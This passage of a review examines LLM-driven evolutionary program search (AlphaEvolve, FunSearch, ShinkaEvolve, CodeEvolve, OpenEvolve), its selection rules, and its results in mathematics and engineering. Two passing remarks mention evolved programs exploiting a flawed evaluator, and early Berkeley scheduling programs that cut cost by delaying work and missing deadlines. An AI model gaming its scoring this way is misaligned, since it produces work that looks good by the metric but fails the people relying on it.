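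AlphaEvolve puts much more into the prompt. In the white paper's image-classifier example, the prompt shows an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly and the current one, which classified 86.2% correctly, along with their other scores. The prompt can also include what a program printed or returned when it ran. The model first writes that the network is small and that more layers and some protection against overfitting might help. It then gives two replacements. One increases the number of blocks of layers from three to six, and the other changes the training algorithm.

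A search-and-replace edit works only if its search text exactly matches a passage in the parent program. For a file of several hundred lines, such edits require much less output from the model than a complete rewrite and leave working code unchanged. A complete rewrite is useful when the new idea needs a different structure. Lange and colleagues use both methods in ShinkaEvolve. If an edit is invalid or would change code outside the marked blocks, ShinkaEvolve sends the error back to the model and prompts it to try again.

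Like AlphaEvolve, CodeEvolve evolves its prompts. It scores each prompt by the highest score of any program written from it. Assumpção and colleagues chose the maximum because a prompt that occasionally leads to an excellent program is valuable even if its other programs are poor. However, this rule favours prompts that the system has used often, since each use is another chance to get a high score by luck.

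AlphaEvolve's fast model is Gemini 2.0 Flash and its stronger one is Gemini 2.0 Pro. When describing the method, Novikov and colleagues don't say how they divide calls between the two.

### What the open systems changed

OpenEvolve closely follows AlphaEvolve's design. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the open reference system, with a MAP-Elites-style archive. ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve differ more from AlphaEvolve, mainly in how they choose parent programs.

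ShinkaEvolve can rank the programs on an island and make the chance of choosing rank r proportional to r^(−α). With α = 0 every program has the same chance, and with a very large α the best one always wins. Its other rule also counts how many children a program already has. The weight of program i is

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_median)) · 1 / (1 + Nᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here Fᵢ is the program's score, F_median is the median score, Nᵢ is the number of children, and λ sets how much the scores matter. Dividing wᵢ by the sum of all the weights gives the probability of choosing the program. The first factor can't exceed 1 and is ½ for the median program, so a program is at most twice as likely to be chosen as a median one with the same number of children. This limits how far a program that exploits a flawed evaluator can take over an island, although it doesn't remove the program.

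CodeEvolve produces programs in two ways. To refine good solutions, it draws a parent with probability proportional to 1/rank and shows the model that parent, its original prompt and several of its ancestors. To look for new approaches, it draws a parent and a prompt uniformly at random, has another model rewrite the prompt, and leaves out the ancestors. When the best score stops improving, a scheduler temporarily uses the second method more often.

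The three programs from before show how much these rules differ. ShinkaEvolve's λ is set to 10 for the example.

| Rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, T = 0.1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| FunSearch, T = 0.05 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| ShinkaEvolve, no children yet | 18% | 33% | 49% |
| ShinkaEvolve, four children for the best program only | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| CodeEvolve, refining | 18% | 27% | 55% |
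| CodeEvolve, exploring | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If every score were ten times larger, FunSearch would pick the best program more than 99.9% of the time at either temperature. CodeEvolve's percentages would stay the same, because it uses only ranks. This makes CodeEvolve easier to move to a new task, but it also means that the size of a program's lead doesn't affect how often it is picked.

The systems also differ in what they share between islands. FunSearch copies the best program of a surviving island into an empty one. ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve let good programs migrate, except for each island's best one, so that the islands stay different. In CodeEvolve, a program can leave its original island only once, and its ancestors do not migrate with it.

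ShinkaEvolve checks whether a new program is too similar to those it already holds. It converts the part of the code that may change into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares this with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program differs meaningfully. A similarity threshold alone could reject useful programs, because changing a constant can improve the score while leaving the text almost identical. The check takes little time compared with a long evaluation.

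To choose among language models, ShinkaEvolve treats them as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. For each model it keeps the number of calls and an estimate of the reward, and it still gives seldom-used models a chance. The reward for a program with score r is

exp(max(r − r_b, 0)) − 1,

where r_b is the score of its parent or of the starting program, whichever is higher. A program that fails to improve earns nothing, so a model can't collect credit for slightly damaging an excellent parent. Lange and colleagues use the exponential to favour models that make bold changes. It does so when scores rise by whole points. A gain of 1 earns about 16 times as much as a gain of 0.1. But when the gains are 0.01 and 0.001, as they often are in circle packing, the ratio is almost exactly 10, and the exponential makes no practical difference.

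Every few generations, ShinkaEvolve summarizes its recent programs and adds the resulting advice to later prompts. CodeEvolve keeps the error logs of failed programs and can show them to the model, whereas FunSearch discards failed programs. TurboEvolve asks the model for several new programs in one call. FunSearch draws four programs from each prompt, but it draws them separately, so the model can't deliberately make them different from one another.

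Designers added these parts to produce better programs with fewer calls. Later sections examine whether a search needs all of them, and records of actual runs show how the calls were used.

### What changes along a line of descent

Pelleriti and colleagues collected the complete records of 121 runs of four open systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) with five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten problems in C++ from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

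The best program was a median of six steps from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most of the budget went into branches that did not lead to the best program. This somewhat overstates the waste, since a program with no successful children may still have served as an example in the prompt that produced the winner. Longer searches can also build longer chains of changes. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive changes.

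Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every edit with one or more of nine types. About two thirds of the edits had more than one label. The most common type was tuning, which means changing numbers such as a step size or the number of restarts. On the mathematical tasks, the best program typically had a third more lines and 70% more numerical constants than the starting program.

The types most likely to raise the score were less common. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a central part of the algorithm, and 1.61 times as high for edits that made the same computation faster. They were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library. This is the highest figure but also the least reliable, because it is based on 104 edits and this was the only type on which the labelling model failed the comparison with a human. One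 such edit added two libraries for numerical optimization and also rebuilt the whole program around them, so the libraries may account for only part of the improvement.

Tuning was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. In one search for well-spread points in a triangle, changing only the cooling rate of an annealing routine raised the score by 0.015. In another case, deleting the program's final phase and adjusting some constants raised the score by 0.067.

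The answer format seems to affect how much the model tunes numbers in the program. On one contest problem, retuning accounted for 20% of the lines deepseek-reasoner changed when it wrote search-and-replace edits, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program. A rewrite changes more lines, which lowers the percentage even if the model adjusts just as many numbers, but a tenfold difference is large enough to suggest that asking for small edits encourages small changes.

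Many of the edits also undo earlier ones. In the median run, about 30% of the added lines had already appeared in the same line of descent and then been deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. The share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as byte-for-byte identical to the deleted ones, but their appendix shows that the 30% also includes lines with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing, so the share that came back unchanged must be smaller. A model that sees only the current program and a few examples has no record of what an ancestor already tried. CodeEvolve shows the model several ancestors, which might help, but the study didn't include CodeEvolve.

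Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much a breakthrough depends on luck. They took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run and sent each original prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs almost always ran but almost never reproduced the original program, and their median score was 76% of the original's. This figure doesn't support the study's claim that the same prompt broadly reproduces the gain, because a fair test would compare the new programs with the parent. If the parent had already scored 95% of the new record, a program at 76% would be much worse than the parent.

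The last experiment separated the effect of a program's structure from that of its constants. Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks. A language model identified the adjustable constants in each program, typically six. Bayesian optimization then tried 24 settings, using the results so far to choose the next values to test. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best score of the run each came from, and 13 matched or beat it. On the task with points in a triangle, a full run had reached 0.521, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

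The evolutionary search had written those intermediate programs, so tuning could not have replaced it from the start. But one call to a model and 24 evaluations could have achieved much of what the search achieved later in these runs. If an ordinary optimizer tuned the constants of programs in the database, the search could use its remaining calls for changes to the algorithm, which only the language model can propose.

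## Results in mathematics

Most of the records that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have set are constructions, such as a set of vectors or an arrangement of spheres. A construction proves that something at least that good exists, but proving that nothing better exists takes a different kind of argument, which these systems don't search for. They can therefore improve only one of the two bounds on the best possible value, and for most of the problems below a gap remains between the best construction and the best proven limit.

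### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 vectors, each with eight entries that are 0, 1 or 2. In a cap set, no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. With two entries per vector, the largest cap set has four members, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. With eight entries there are 6,561 possible vectors, and FunSearch's set is 3% larger than the previous largest known cap set, which had 496.

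Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs reached 512. At that rate, repeating the experiment would take about 24 runs for an even chance of success, because (136/140)²⁴ is close to ½. Four successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the number of runs needed could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 90.

### Admissible sets and the capacity bound

Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets grow as the vectors get longer. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set with n entries per vector, the capacity is the value that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n grows. A cap set with s vectors proves that the capacity is at least s^(1/n). The 512 vectors give a bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is lower than the 2.2180 already proved. Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into very large ones.

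An admissible set also consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has length n and exactly w nonzero entries, and no two vectors have their nonzero entries in the same set of positions. For any three vectors, there must be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order. The set can have at most as many vectors as there are ways to choose w positions out of n. A set that reaches this limit is called full and written I(n, w). I(12, 7) has 792 vectors, and I(15, 10) has 3,003.

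Three of five FunSearch runs found a full I(12, 7). All three sets had a symmetry that fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then searched only among symmetric sets, and two of five runs found a full I(15, 10). The best result, a partial set with n = 24 and w = 17, raised the capacity bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. All 15 runs on these three cases beat the old bound, so an improved bound is much easier to reproduce than the 512 vectors.

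The increase of 0.0022 compounds, so the ratio of the new guaranteed cap set size to the old one doubles with every 700 or so extra entries. The best proven upper limit on the capacity is 2.756, so most of the gap between the bounds remains.

Finding the full I(15, 10) took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating this many would cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, but that estimate is for StarCoder, which didn't find the full set in any of its five runs. Codey found it in two runs out of five. If a Codey run cost the same, each success would cost $2,000 to $3,500 on average.

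They also gave the problem to a conventional constraint solver, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra help, the solver found a full I(9, 5) but none of the four larger sets they tried. With constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand from smaller cases, it got as far as I(11, 7). FunSearch found every set up to I(12, 7) without the symmetry.

A related problem comes from communication theory. Eleven symbols stand in a circle, and a noisy channel can confuse each symbol with its two neighbours. The goal is to find as many four-symbol words as possible that the receiver can never mistake for one another. The largest known set had 748 words, and FunSearch found one with 754. For circles of seven and nine symbols, it only matched the known records.

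### Multiplying matrices

To multiply two matrices, the usual method combines the rows of the first with the columns of the second. For two 2×2 matrices, this takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of more additions. An algorithm of his type for C = A × B first computes R products,

m_r = (a weighted sum of entries of A) × (a weighted sum of entries of B), for r = 1, …, R,

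and then obtains each entry of C as a weighted sum of the m_r. The weights are fixed numbers, and multiplying by them doesn't count. A three-dimensional table of numbers, called the matrix-multiplication tensor, records which products of entries belong in which entry of C. The tensor's rank is the smallest R for which such an algorithm exists.

The entries of A and B can themselves be matrices, so the same algorithm can be applied at several levels. Strassen's method, applied at two levels, multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that needs 48. The saving grows with each level. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of the new algorithm use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

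Novikov and colleagues point out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but those methods don't have the form above and can't be reused on larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve's algorithm works for ordinary numbers, but its weights are complex numbers.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, argued that the algorithm's use of complex numbers removes much of its practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for real matrices the algorithm's 48 multiplications could require between 50 and 144 real ones. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who disclaims expertise in the subject, also doubted the algorithm's theoretical interest. Applied recursively to N×N matrices, it needs a number of multiplications that grows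 as N^2.792. Strassen's exponent is 2.807, and the best theoretical algorithms, which are useless in practice, have an exponent of about 2.37.

In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic answered the objection about complex numbers by converting AlphaEvolve's algorithm into one with rational coefficients, which multiplies real 4×4 matrices with 48 real multiplications. The doubt about practical value is still partly justified, because a program also spends time on additions and moving data, and this algorithm saves only one multiplication in 49 at each level of recursion.

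The 4×4 case was one of 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known algorithm for 14 of them, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. Each improvement saved between one and three multiplications. The largest proportional saving was for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, from 66 multiplications to 63. For 6×6 matrices, AlphaEvolve needed 156 multiplications, while the best known algorithm needed 153. Another group found an equally good algorithm for one of the 14 improved sizes, a 4×5 matrix times a 5×6 matrix, at about the same time. Novikov and colleagues also say that starting from a program with their own ideas in it gave better results for some sizes, though the 4×4 algorithm came from a simple starting program.

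### Spheres, overlaps and sums

The white paper covers more than 50 other mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In many of the matched cases, the known construction may already be optimal. Three of the improvements are on problems with a long history.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The arrangement consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, and any two of them are farther apart than any point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side between the points is therefore the longest, so the angle at the origin is more than 60° and spheres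 placed in those directions cannot overlap. Because the coordinates are whole numbers, anyone can check this with exact arithmetic.

In the minimum-overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, one splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets, A and B, of n numbers each. For every whole number k, one counts the pairs of a in A and b in B such that a − b = k. The aim is to keep the largest of these counts as small as possible. For large n, this minimum is about C · n, and the problem is to find C. A 2016 construction showed that C is at most 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered this bound to 0.380924. TTT-Discover, a system that trains its model during the search, reported 0.380876 in January 2026.

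The sums-and-differences problem compares the set of all sums from two sets of whole numbers with the set of all differences. Take U = {0, 1, 3}. Adding its members in pairs gives six different results, and subtracting them gives seven. The question is how much larger the set of differences can be for very large sets, and the answer is an exponent C. Any finite set U that contains 0 and no negative numbers gives a lower bound,

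C ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2 · max(U) + 1),

provided that |U − U| is at most 2 · max(U) + 1. The set {0, 1, 3} gives 1 + log(7/6) / log 7, or about 1.079. The record before AlphaEvolve was 1.14465. AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479 and then one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584.

That record lasted about a week. Robert Gerbicz reached 1.173050 in May 2025 using an explicit construction and no language model, and Fan Zheng raised this to 1.173077 soon afterwards. Gerbicz's improvement on AlphaEvolve was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the earlier literature.

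### Large gains and tiny ones

The size of a gain is easier to judge against the room that was left. The table below measures each one as a share of the gap between the old record and the best proven limit. Two of the problems use a function called f∗f, which records how much a non-negative function f overlaps with its own mirror image at every shift. In the peak problem, f has a total area of 1 and lies within an interval of length ½, and the peak of f∗f should be as low as possible. In the flatness problem, the score is

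∫(f∗f)² / (max(f∗f) · ∫f∗f),

which would be 1 if f∗f were perfectly level with vertical sides. The remaining problem concerns difference bases. A difference base for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and the score is the square of its size divided by n, so lower is better. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} produces every difference from 1 to 6 and scores 16/6, or about 2.667.

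| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness of f∗f | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 1 | 65% |
| Difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 8% |
| Sums and differences | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.3333 | 7% |
| Peak of f∗f | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.28 | 3% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |
| Minimum overlap | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.15% |

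These percentages can understate a gain, because a proven limit may be far from anything achievable. For example, 593 spheres could be the true maximum. Still, the flatness result is clearly a much larger gain than the last two.

AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li then got 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a solution in the direction that improves its score fastest. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran their experiment for longer. Within a few hours, AlphaEvolve's programs were also using gradient-based methods, and after several more hours they reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the search and how much from the extra computing. On the peak problem, none of the many optimization methods tested in a later comparison beat AlphaEvolve's 1.5032.

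AlphaEvolve made a tiny gain in circle packing, raising the score for 26 circles from 2.634 to 2.6358, or less than 0.1%. It made a larger gain in packing 12 hexagons into a bigger one, reducing the outer hexagon's side from 4 to 3.942, or about 1.5%.

A small numerical step can still be hard to achieve. The Ramsey number R(s, t) is the smallest group size at which there must be either s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers. For example, R(3, 3) is 6. In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each:

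| Ramsey number | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |

Davis also allows that the small gain in the kissing number may matter, since mathematicians have sometimes been excited by much smaller percentage gains. But he found the two earlier papers that reached 592 more interesting. The 593rd sphere came with no idea comparable to theirs. One paper obtained 592 from a general study of geometric symmetries, and the other improved a standard optimization method that applies in many dimensions.

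A record means that the system beat the best published result, which a modest method could do if few people had worked on the problem or nobody had tried a long numerical search. The flatness problem suggests that this happens, since Boyer and Li beat AlphaEvolve's first record with an approach that has been standard for decades. The figures above also don't show how well Gemini would have done without the database, given the same evaluator and as many attempts.

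### Sixty-seven problems

Davis complained that Google DeepMind had published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, so nobody could tell what kind of problem suits it. He wondered, for instance, whether the team had tried the kissing problem only in 11 dimensions, where the gap between the known bounds is especially wide. Georgiev and colleagues largely met this complaint in November 2025 by reporting all 67 problems they had tried, including those they attempted only briefly. Their table of kissing numbers covers dimensions 1 to 11 and marks where AlphaEvolve matched the record.

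Some of the quickest successes were probably recall. For several classical inequalities, the best function is already known, and it is often a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed the right kind of function immediately or within two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues interpret this as the model recognizing each inequality from its scoring formula.

The result was different for the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which concerns averages of a function over intervals. The model did not seem to connect the scoring formula with the literature. Mathematicians had already proved the exact answer, about 1.5675, but AlphaEvolve's search reached only 1.5080. When asked for a general pattern, it soon found one that approaches 1.5, and with hints from a published construction it got to about 1.533, still well short of the known answer.

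In another test, Georgiev and colleagues hid the problem from AlphaEvolve. They asked for a function that maximizes an unnamed score and said only that the score was related to number theory. The score was a lower bound in an elementary approach to counting prime numbers. AlphaEvolve identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in number theory, as important, but its bound of 0.938 was below the 0.9926 that James Sylvester had obtained by hand in the nineteenth century.

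AlphaEvolve also struggled to find polynomials with coefficients of +1 or −1 whose size varies as little as possible around a circle. Its results were comparable with earlier ones up to about degree 40, but got worse at higher degrees. Changing a coefficient from +1 to −1 is a jump, so the search can't approach a good solution through small adjustments. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve generally does best when the score changes smoothly.

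Other failures are less informative. AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples to Sidorenko's conjecture about networks, Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices and several conjectures about polynomials, and found none, but none exist if the conjectures are true.

One experiment exposed a mistake by the researchers. They were studying an inequality with two adjustable constants and believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make it true. They used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that rule out all the other pairs, but it found none for some of them. They had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions, that the roots of the polynomial add up to zero. They corrected the analysis and proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

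### What the experts contributed

AlphaEvolve on its own failed to beat the old record of 2.6571 for difference bases. Georgiev and colleagues then gave it working code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction from algebra, and it reached 2.6390. The 8% of the gap in the table is therefore a joint result, since an expert chose the family of constructions and the search found a good way to use it.

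The Kakeya needle problem shows the limits of AlphaEvolve without researchers' help. The task is to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that together they cover as little area as possible. For fixed values of n, AlphaEvolve beat a standard construction by Keich within five to ten steps of evolution. But when it had to write a single program that worked for every n, the programs it found unaided did worse than Keich's construction for large n. It produced competitive programs only after the researchers suggested Keich's construction as a starting point. Those programs still covered more area than necessary for n just above each power of two, until the researchers noticed and asked for a correction.

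A related problem on finite grids led to the most complete result. The points of the grid have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, and a Kakeya set must contain a line in every direction. For half of the primes, roughly speaking (those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4), AlphaEvolve found a set with exactly

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points.

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points. Google's Deep Think proved the formula, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer can check line by line. The mathematical gain is slight, because the formula for an earlier construction has the same first two terms and differs only in the smaller ones.

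In four dimensions, the new set was nearly identical to one already in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues stress that they had not given AlphaEvolve the paper describing that earlier set, but the paper may have been in the model's training data, so this could be rediscovery or recall. They had to check Deep Think's proof for this case by hand, because it used elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof.

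For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think could hardly analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added some randomness, which gave a better construction than AlphaEvolve's and a new record for three or more dimensions. This became the basis of a separate paper by Terence Tao. Another of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired a second paper by Tao, so Davis's worry that such results lead nowhere doesn't hold for all of them.

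Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it than when a non-specialist did. They don't give figures for this, but the difference-base and Kakeya results are consistent with it. They think the system is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody has had time to look for it, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a new insight.

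This supports one of Davis's other doubts. He noted that AlphaEvolve has many settings and that nobody outside Google could tell how much experience or trial and error went into each record. He asked for the human time, the number of attempts and the computing used, for failures as well as successes. Georgiev and colleagues report some of this, including the preparation time, dozens of repeated runs on the peak problem, and a cost of a few dollars for beating the old record with the cheapest model. They chose this simple problem partly because its programs are quick to evaluate, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of the harder records.

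## Results in engineering

In engineering, the evolved program is the product, so it has to work on inputs that the evaluator does not cover. The evaluator is usually a timer or a simulator that replays past workloads. Most of the figures below come from the organization that ran the search, and they are most convincing where it also tested the program on new data or measured its performance in actual use.

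### Google's own systems

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns incoming jobs to machines. A machine with free memory but no free processor capacity can't take another job, so its memory is stranded. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines able to run a job, starting from the function then in use. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the evolved score is

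−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, alongside its other objectives. The sum m/c + c/m is 2 when the two shares are equal and grows as they move apart, so the function avoids machines on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other. For example, a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory could go to one of three machines:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
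|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 4 cores, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The first machine is chosen, and its remaining 6 cores and 24 GB are in the same proportion as before. The last machine would have 56 GB left but only 2 cores.

Novikov and colleagues scored the candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, then tested the best one on more recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google installed it on all its machines, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. By May 2025 it had been in service for more than a year. This is the best supported of Google's four results from that year because live measurements agreed with the simulator, although outsiders can't check those measurements. Novikov and colleagues also say the function performed better than a deep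 reinforcement learning approach, but they give no figures.

Gemini's training relies on a matrix-multiplication kernel, a small program written for a particular chip. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix shapes and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half for the search and half for testing. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did, and Google put it into production.

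The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is consistent with the kernel's reported speedup if it had taken up 4% or 5% of the training time. The saving in engineers' time is less clear. The white paper says that days of automated experiments replaced several months of work, while the announcement from the same week says they replaced weeks.

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the TPU to reduce its area and power use. It removed unnecessary bits from the circuit's description in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much area or power it saved. They report that the synthesis tools, which later turn such descriptions into circuits, found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip might have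 been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

In the last of the 2025 cases, AlphaEvolve edited intermediate code generated by a compiler, which people rarely edit. The code came from FlashAttention, a fast kernel for attention, the core computation in most language models, and was used in one heavily used model running on GPUs. The evaluator timed each version and compared its output with the original's on random inputs. Compared with the compiler's output, which was already highly optimized, the kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The white paper presents the use of such edits in compilers as a future possibility, so this result has less practical support than the results for the scheduler and the matrix kernel.

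### The impact report of May 2026

A year later, Novikov and colleagues published a list of further applications:

| Application | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DNA analysis | DeepConsensus, a model that corrects sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Power grids | a neural network that proposes power flows | feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% |
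| Spanner, Google's database | rules for merging stored data | 20% less write amplification |
| Quantum computing | circuits for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor | 10 times less error |
| Natural disasters | models that predict risk in 20 categories | 5% higher accuracy overall |

Variants are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The report gives only the relative reduction in errors, so it's unclear how many remain. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at PacBio, which makes the sequencing instruments, says in the report that the accuracy is meaningfully higher. He is an outside user, but the report includes no measurements from him.

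The power-grid task is to find the cheapest way to generate and route electricity while meeting demand and keeping every line within its limits. A trained network can propose a solution quickly, but one that violates these constraints needs repairs that take substantial computation. The share of solutions needing repair fell from 86% to less than 12%, a large improvement on a network that usually failed. These figures don't compare the improved network with a conventional solver or measure the cost of its feasible solutions.

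Write amplification is the amount of data a database writes to storage divided by the amount it was asked to write. It is above 1 because the database repeatedly merges and rewrites its files. If Spanner had been writing 10 GB for each new gigabyte, a 20% reduction would cut that to 8 GB. The quantum circuits were compared with circuits that researchers had optimized by conventional methods.

The report also lists results from Google Cloud customers. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger made its machine-learned models of atomic forces about four times faster. FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4%, which saves more than 15,000 km a year. If both of FM Logistic's figures describe the same routes, its vehicles had been covering about 145,000 km a year on them, so the 10.4% improvement came from a fairly small operation.

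The report doesn't describe the evaluators, the number of runs or any tests on new data. It is also partly advertising, since Google was already offering AlphaEvolve to customers. The figures are good evidence that people have found uses for the system in many fields, but weak evidence of how large the gains would be for other users.

### Eleven problems at Berkeley

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about its experiments with OpenEvolve, which students at the University of California, Berkeley, tried on eleven problems in computer systems in the summer of 2025. No search cost more than $20 or took more than 12 hours, excluding the researchers' preparation, which usually took between a few hours and a few days.

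One problem was how to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than ordinary ones, but can take them back at any time. Each interruption delays the job, which has to set up again on another machine. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the work done with a steady schedule. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any spot instance available, even one likely to disappear before doing much work.

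OpenEvolve started from a simpler greedy policy and used the simulator from the paper that introduced Uniform Progress. The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, and Cheng and colleagues report the final result on the full set. After 389 of 400 iterations, it produced a policy that tracks how long recent spot instances have lasted and waits if they have been short-lived and there is time to spare. The policy's cost savings were 7% higher on average than those of Uniform Progress, and it met every deadline. This is one of the more convincing results, because the baseline came from an award-winning paper and most of the workloads were not used in the search.

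In a second version, the job could also move between cloud regions. No published policy existed for this version, so the researchers adapted Uniform Progress to try the regions in turn. The evolved policy cut costs by 26% compared with this baseline, which was easier to beat because it was their own quick extension. Early in the search, several programs saved money by delaying work and then missed their deadlines.

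### Faster code with the same output

A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Heavily used experts can overload the GPUs they run on, so a balancing program copies them and redistributes the copies. DeepSeek's open-source balancer took 540 milliseconds to do this. An unpublished balancer from a frontier AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds, and the program that OpenEvolve evolved took 3.7 milliseconds, with the same quality of balance.

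The evolved program replaced slow Python loops with operations on whole tables of numbers, and it assigned experts to GPUs in a snake pattern. With eight experts and four GPUs, it sorts the experts by load, assigns the first four to GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and assigns the rest to GPUs 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the loads are 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each GPU has a total load of 9. The lab's balancer used the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the model was trained on that code, since it isn't public. But a snake pattern is a familiar way to share things fairly, so the model may have learned the idea elsewhere.

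The program is about 150 times faster than DeepSeek's, but that ratio mostly reflects how slow DeepSeek's program, the starting point, was. It is also five times faster than the lab's own well-optimized program, though outsiders can't reproduce that comparison without access to the lab's code.

Another search sped up database queries that call a language model once for every row of a table. When two consecutive prompts begin with the same text, the model can reuse its earlier computation for that part. A program can therefore save work by reordering the rows and columns so that neighbouring prompts share long openings. The score was

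½ · (hit rate) + ½ · 1 / (1 + running time),

where the hit rate is the share of text that the model can reuse, and the running time is that of the reordering program. The evolved program had about the same hit rate as the best published method and ran three times as fast.

This score rewards speed heavily. If time is measured in seconds, cutting it from 3 to 1 raises the score by 0.125, as much as raising the hit rate by 25 percentage points. In practice, the higher hit rate may be worth far more, because the language model usually takes much longer than the reordering. The search improved speed, which was easier to improve but may matter little to the user.

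### Scheduling under different rules

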